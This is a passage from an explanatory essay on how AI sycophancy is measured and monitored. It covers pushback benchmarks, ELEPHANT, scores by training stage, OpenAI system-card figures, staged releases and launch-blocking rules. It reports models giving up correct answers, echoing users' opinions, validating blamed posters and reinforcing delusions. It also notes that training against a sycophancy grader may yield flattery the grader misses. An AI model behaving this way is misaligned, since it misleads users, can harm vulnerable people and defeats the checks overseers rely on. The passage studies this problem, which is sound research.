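Small choices in the test script can change the score a great deal. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval's finding that models give in more often when the user objects before they answer than after. At the two weakest levels of objection, the early objection named a specific answer and the late one didn't. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

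Moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the original question also made one small model give in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. A developer who compares checkpoints therefore has to keep the script fixed, and should repeat the comparison with a second script in case the first favors one of them. Gupta and colleagues also sampled 20 answers to each prompt. A model that gives in 20% of the time will usually hold firm in its single most likely answer, so a test of that answer alone would detect no sycophancy.

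**Comparison with human verdicts.** Personal conflicts have no answer key, so ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, relies on Reddit verdicts and counts a model as sycophantic if it clears a poster whom the community blamed. The benchmark also has 1,591 pairs of posts in which the second retells the conflict from the other person's side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably siding with whoever is asking. For open-ended advice, an AI judge checks the model's replies and human replies for the same behaviors, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

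The Reddit community heard only one side, and its verdicts reflect its own norms. Results from the paired posts depend less on any single verdict being right. The wording of the request may also affect the result, so *SyPS* (2026) runs items from this benchmark through several versions of the prompt.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran all three kinds of test on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at every major stage of training. Averaged over the models, sycophancy developed like this:

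| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers under pushback | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Matching the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. A developer who tests only the finished model could therefore blame RLHF for sycophancy that came from the example answers. To detect drift caused by preference training, the developer has to run the same test on the checkpoint from just before that training.

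These results don't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because the three models were trained on fixed comparisons with DPO or a related method, and none had a reward based on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from live users. The averages also hide some late changes. OLMo 3 matched users' opinions in 82% of cases after preference training and 94% after a further stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The opinion test also leaves out answers that take no clear position, so it can't show whether a model has learned to avoid taking one.

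OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the most direct figures from a developer. On a fixed set of conversations resembling real use, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons first. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, which had not been done in the A/B test of April 2025. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

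The card gives no starting rate for the live figures, so a fall of 69% could be a drop from 20% to about 6% or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A better score may therefore mean less flattery or flattery that the grader doesn't recognize, as with any detector used as a training penalty. The card reports that people agreed with its grader for factual errors 75% of the time, but its section on sycophancy has no such comparison.

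Later tests concentrate on users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long conversations with simulated users, in which graders check every reply against policies on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed the policies in roughly 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

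If violations were independent, a model that complied in 99% of its replies would still have about a 40% chance of at least one violation in a 50-reply conversation. OpenAI designs these test conversations to be difficult, so violations should be less common in ordinary use. The scores also provide little evidence about milder flattery, such as praise for a weak business plan, because that wouldn't break a policy on self-harm.

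Outside tests help check the company's figures. Anthropic had an automated agent hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's mid-2025 models, and was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3. Digital Trends reports that, more recently, researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o. The non-profit lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or unhealthy dependence.

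### Monitoring a model in use

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that before April 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. After GPT-5 came out, the company analyzed a statistical sample. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%.

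At rates this low, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, so people need to check a sample of the flagged conversations. A random sample of answers gives more weight to heavy users than a random sample of users does, and an answer may look harmless until it is read with the rest of the conversation. The director of a Stanford lab that tested GPT-5 found that the model handled individual mental health problems well but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

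Complaints can reveal a problem that nobody has written a test for, as the emails of March 2025 might have done. They are a poor measure of how common the problem is, because they also increase with the number of users and with press coverage. They may be most useful as a source of new tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI collected conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors, and checked whether the new model repeated the errors. This approach would miss flattery that users enjoyed and didn't report.

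Some effects appear only over weeks. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more. To find out what a model update does, a developer has to assign it to users at random.

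A staged release lets a developer separate the effect of a new model from changes in how people use it. The developer gives the new model to a random share of users, keeps a comparison group on the old one for several weeks, and has independent graders read samples from both. Suppose the graders find flattery in 2.0% of answers before the release, and a month later in 3.0% of answers from the new model and 2.5% from the old one. The old model hasn't changed, so its half-point rise must come from its users, who may be asking more personal questions. The other half point is the effect of the new model. If the developer had only compared answers before and after the release, they would have attributed the whole increase to the update.

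| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| All users before and after a full release | Neither the model nor the requests | The model, the users or both have changed |
| The same model in two different months | The model | Users or their requests have changed |
| Both models on the same recorded prompts | The requests | The models behave differently |
| Both models with randomly assigned users | The period and the mix of users | The new model has an effect, including on how people use it |

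The grading standard must stay the same throughout all four comparisons. The developer should also follow everyone originally assigned to each group, including people who stop using the chatbot. If users who dislike flattery leave, those who remain will look more satisfied.

Running the old and new models on the same recorded prompts is the easiest way to tell a change in the model from a change in its users, and it can be done before release. OpenAI estimated GPT-5.5's rates of disallowed content on a sample of de-identified user traffic. The method is weaker for long conversations because the user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote. It can't show whether a more flattering model would gradually lead people to ask for more reassurance.

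Outsiders can do little of this monitoring themselves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, it is largely unclear how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model first in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier post, it had said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

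The sycophancy scores for GPT-5 followed three months later. There is also evidence that OpenAI has become better at communicating model changes. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it published a system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), for a later change to ChatGPT's default models.

In the clearest documented use of blocking tests, OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment evaluations before wider use inside the company, and paused work that did not meet its new safeguards. The published evaluations check, among other things, whether the model respects access restrictions and reports its work honestly. OpenAI can evidently make a release depend on behavior, but a model could pass these evaluations and still flatter its users. It is less clear whether testers' impressions have since stopped a launch that the A/B results supported.

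A blocking rule also needs a threshold. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a default chat model, OpenAI compares it with its predecessor using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails. If 30 prompts pass only with the old model and 10 only with the new one, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. OpenAI reports significant declines in two categories, from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. It released the model anyway, so a significant decline does not automatically block a launch. A developer could apply the same test to sycophancy and decide before seeing the results how large a decline is unacceptable.

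Such a rule may be hard to follow because a less flattering model can lose users' approval. Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with goals that included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The withdrawn April update had done well on a similar measure.
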